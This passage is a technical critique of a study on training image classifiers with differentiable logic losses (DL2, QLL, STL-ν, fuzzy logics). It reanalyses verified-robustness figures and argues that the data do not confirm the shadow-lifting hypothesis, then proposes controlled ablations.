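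Results also vary widely between networks. On classification robustness, QLL's share is 46.0 ± 23.2% and DL2's is 10.4 ± 21.6% (mean ± standard deviation over the five networks). DL2's standard deviation is close to the largest possible for five non-negative shares with that mean. Its best network must have reached at least 46%, about QLL's average, while the other four had shares near zero.

The verifier also timed out on many images. On classification robustness, it left 30.0% of the images undecided with QLL and 26.4% with DL2. Even if all of DL2's undecided images satisfied the property, only 36.8% of the images would satisfy it, below the 46.0% proved for QLL. On clothing/footwear, DL2 could likewise reach at most 67.6% and STL-ν 60.8%, below the 87.2% proved for QLL.

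The fuzzy figures for exactly-one may come from fewer than five networks. Five networks tested on all 68 photographs can't average 3.4%, because 11 proofs out of 340 give 3.2% and 12 give 3.5%. With three networks, 7 proofs out of 204 would give 3.4%.

### Do the results confirm shadow-lifting?

Flinkow and colleagues conclude that their experiments confirm the 2020 hypothesis about shadow-lifting, because the fuzzy logics did worse than the logics with shadow-lifting. They add that the range of the scores may also contribute to the difference. The results in the table are stronger reasons to doubt their conclusion.

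Product logic is shadow-lifting and Gödel logic isn't, yet both scored 0 on classification robustness, and they differ by only half a point on not-both and on exactly-one. STL-ν is also shadow-lifting and scored 0 on classification robustness on both datasets. DL2 is shadow-lifting, but on the dice it did about as well as training on data alone for not-both and slightly worse for exactly-one.

Strong robustness gives the cleanest comparison of the losses because its formula is a single inequality, so the choice of conjunction can't affect the result. STL-ν and QLL both use the signed difference between the logit and the threshold. Their published results agree in every column, as one would expect if the same seeds produced the same networks. DL2 reached 24.2% and the other two reached 93.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, DL2 reached 15.2% and the other two reached 99.0%.

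DL2 clips the difference between the two sides of a comparison at 0, and here this clipping accounts for both the range of the scores and DL2's vanishing gradients. Flinkow and colleagues attribute the difference in results to those two factors, but say that all three logics interpret comparisons in the same way. DL2 stops raising the correct logit at 0.7, so a slightly worse perturbation that the search missed but the verifier considers can push it back below. The signed score keeps raising the logit past 0.7, which builds up a margin.

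Strong robustness is unusually easy to satisfy with a margin, because adding the same constant to all ten logits satisfies it for every image without changing any label or the cross-entropy. The signed loss keeps rewarding a larger constant, while DL2 stops doing so at the threshold. The optimiser moves a weight by up to about 0.001 per step, so over the 11,800 training steps the constant could grow to about 10. A high score on strong robustness therefore doesn't mean that the labels are stable under perturbation.

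An engineer can also get a margin from DL2 by training against larger perturbations than the specification requires. When the verifier checked DL2's networks at half the perturbation size used in training, it proved strong robustness for 95.6% of the digit images, compared with 100% for STL-ν and QLL, which narrowed the gap from 69 points to about 4. On classification robustness at half the training size, the fuzzy logics still score 0 and STL-ν reaches only 1.4%, while DL2 reaches 38.6% and QLL 88.2%.

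### Searches that find no violations

The same flat scores explain why the fuzzy logics did so badly whatever their conjunction. The search for a bad perturbation usually starts near an image that the network labels correctly, where DL2 and the fuzzy logics give it no gradient to follow. Training on the perturbations it returns is therefore much like training on random ones, which rarely violate the rule.

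Flinkow and colleagues attacked each network twice, once with the logic it was trained on and once with QLL. The table gives the percentage of digit images on which the attack found no violation of classification robustness.

| Training | Attack with the same logic | Attack with QLL | Proved by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Product | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 |
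| STL-ν | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0 |
| QLL | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 |

A QLL attack breaks the Gödel and product networks on 99.7% of the images, although they would be the most robust in the table if each network were judged by attacks with its own logic. Comparing the two logics therefore provides little evidence about their conjunctions, because shadow-lifting determines how the gradient is shared among violated clauses, and violated clauses were rare in training with either logic.

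The problem may have been even worse on not-both. The Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks match the networks trained on data alone in accuracy and verified share, including the standard deviations, to every printed digit. The simplest explanation is that their logical loss never produced a gradient, so training gave the same networks as training on data alone.

In the 2025 comparison by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, the attack found no violations for either DL2 or the fuzzy logic. At the same perturbation size, however, the verifier proved the property for only 73 of the 500 images with DL2 and 27 with the fuzzy logic.

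### Why QLL did better than STL-ν

Flat scores can't explain why STL-ν scored 0 on classification robustness, because its comparisons keep their slope. One reason may be that QLL's loss for this property is almost the same as a loss that researchers already use for robust training. Let y_c be the logit of the correct label. As Flinkow and colleagues write the property, the conjunction includes every label, even the correct one compared with itself, so the QLL loss is

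(1/p)·log(Σ e^(p·(yᵢ − y_c))), summed over all labels i.

At p = 1 this is the cross-entropy, −log(e^(y_c) / Σ e^(yᵢ)). In the running example, with logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 2.4, the network gives "4" a probability of 0.323, so both losses are 1.131. At p = 5, the QLL loss is one fifth of the cross-entropy computed on logits multiplied by five. Training with QLL on this property is therefore ordinary adversarial training with rescaled logits.

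The comparison of the two logics is also uneven because the STL-ν networks couldn't be trained on a formula with the trivial clause y_c ≤ y_c. In QLL, this clause reduces the gradient from images that already satisfy the rule. Suppose "4" leads both rivals by 2 logits. At p = 5, the slopes of the two real clauses add up to about 0.00009 in QLL. In STL-ν without the trivial clause, they add up to 1, as much as for an image that violates both clauses equally. Most of STL-ν's gradient can therefore come from images that already satisfy the rule.

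This can't be the whole explanation. The clothing/footwear property has no trivial clause, so QLL's slopes add up to 1 for every image there as well, yet QLL still reached 87.2% against STL-ν's 25.8%. The two logics score the comparisons identically and both conjunctions are shadow-lifting, so the cause must be some other difference between the conjunctions. STL-ν isn't monotone, so its gradient sometimes pushes a clause in the wrong direction. It also measures the gaps between clauses relative to the lowest score, while QLL measures them in logits. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

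### Does closeness to the minimum help?

Flinkow and colleagues credit the success of STL-ν and QLL to their closeness to the minimum and maximum, and they trace STL-ν's lag behind QLL to its less faithful gradient. They acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from that of the score range. But they did run both logics at four parameter values on two properties, which holds the range and the scoring of comparisons fixed:

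| ν or p | STL-ν, clothing/footwear | QLL, clothing/footwear | STL-ν, not-both | QLL, not-both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4% | 97.4% | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 90.4% | 73.8% | 82.9% |
| 5 | 25.8% | 87.2% | 73.5% | 69.7% |
| 10 | 26.6% | 88.0% | 71.5% | 72.1% |

In all four columns the share is lower at 10 than at 1, whereas the shares should rise from top to bottom if closeness to the minimum helped. Most of these differences are smaller than the spread between seeds, which is usually 10 to 20 points, so they don't prove that softer connectives are better. But raising ν from 1 to 10 brings STL-ν's gradient much closer to that of the minimum and hardly changes STL-ν's share on clothing/footwear.

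The results for the fuzzy logics are inconclusive too. Gödel, Yager and product logic performed alike, although they differ in how close their conjunction and disjunction are to the minimum and maximum. The flat comparisons these logics use would have hidden any difference in performance.

### Separating the causes

Changing the logic in the 2026 experiments also changes how it scores a satisfied comparison, how its conjunction shares the gradient, and how well the search finds violations. A better experiment would use the same fixed search for every network, so that all train on equally difficult perturbations, and vary one thing at a time.

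| Comparison | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| QLL at p = 5 against the plain minimum, both on signed margins | sharing the gradient among clauses, including shadow-lifting |
| Log-sum-exp on signed margins against log-sum-exp on clipped margins | the slope of a satisfied comparison |
| QLL against STL-ν, both without the trivial clause | the remaining differences between the two conjunctions |
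| QLL against adversarial training with plain cross-entropy | the benefit of the logic beyond that of the search |

The plain minimum on signed margins is the most important missing case. It is QLL at infinite p, so it differs from QLL at finite p mainly in being idempotent and lacking shadow-lifting. If it trained as well as finite-p QLL, shadow-lifting would matter little for these properties, but much worse results would be the first direct evidence that shadow-lifting helps when training a classifier.

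It would also help to record how many clauses are violated or nearly violated at each perturbation the search returns. If only one incorrect label usually comes close to the correct one, there is little gradient to share among the clauses, and even a perfect conjunction couldn't improve on the minimum.

Each comparison would need to test several weights for the logical loss. Flinkow and colleagues use a fixed rescaling that treats the logics equally, but it may suit some better than others, given the sensitivity reported in the 2023 preview.

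Five networks per logic are too few to detect moderate differences. With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a true difference of 10 points with 80% probability requires about 63 networks per logic. The 2026 study trained and verified 260 networks in about 12.5 days on one machine. At that rate, 63 networks for each of five variants would take about 15 days for one property and one weight.
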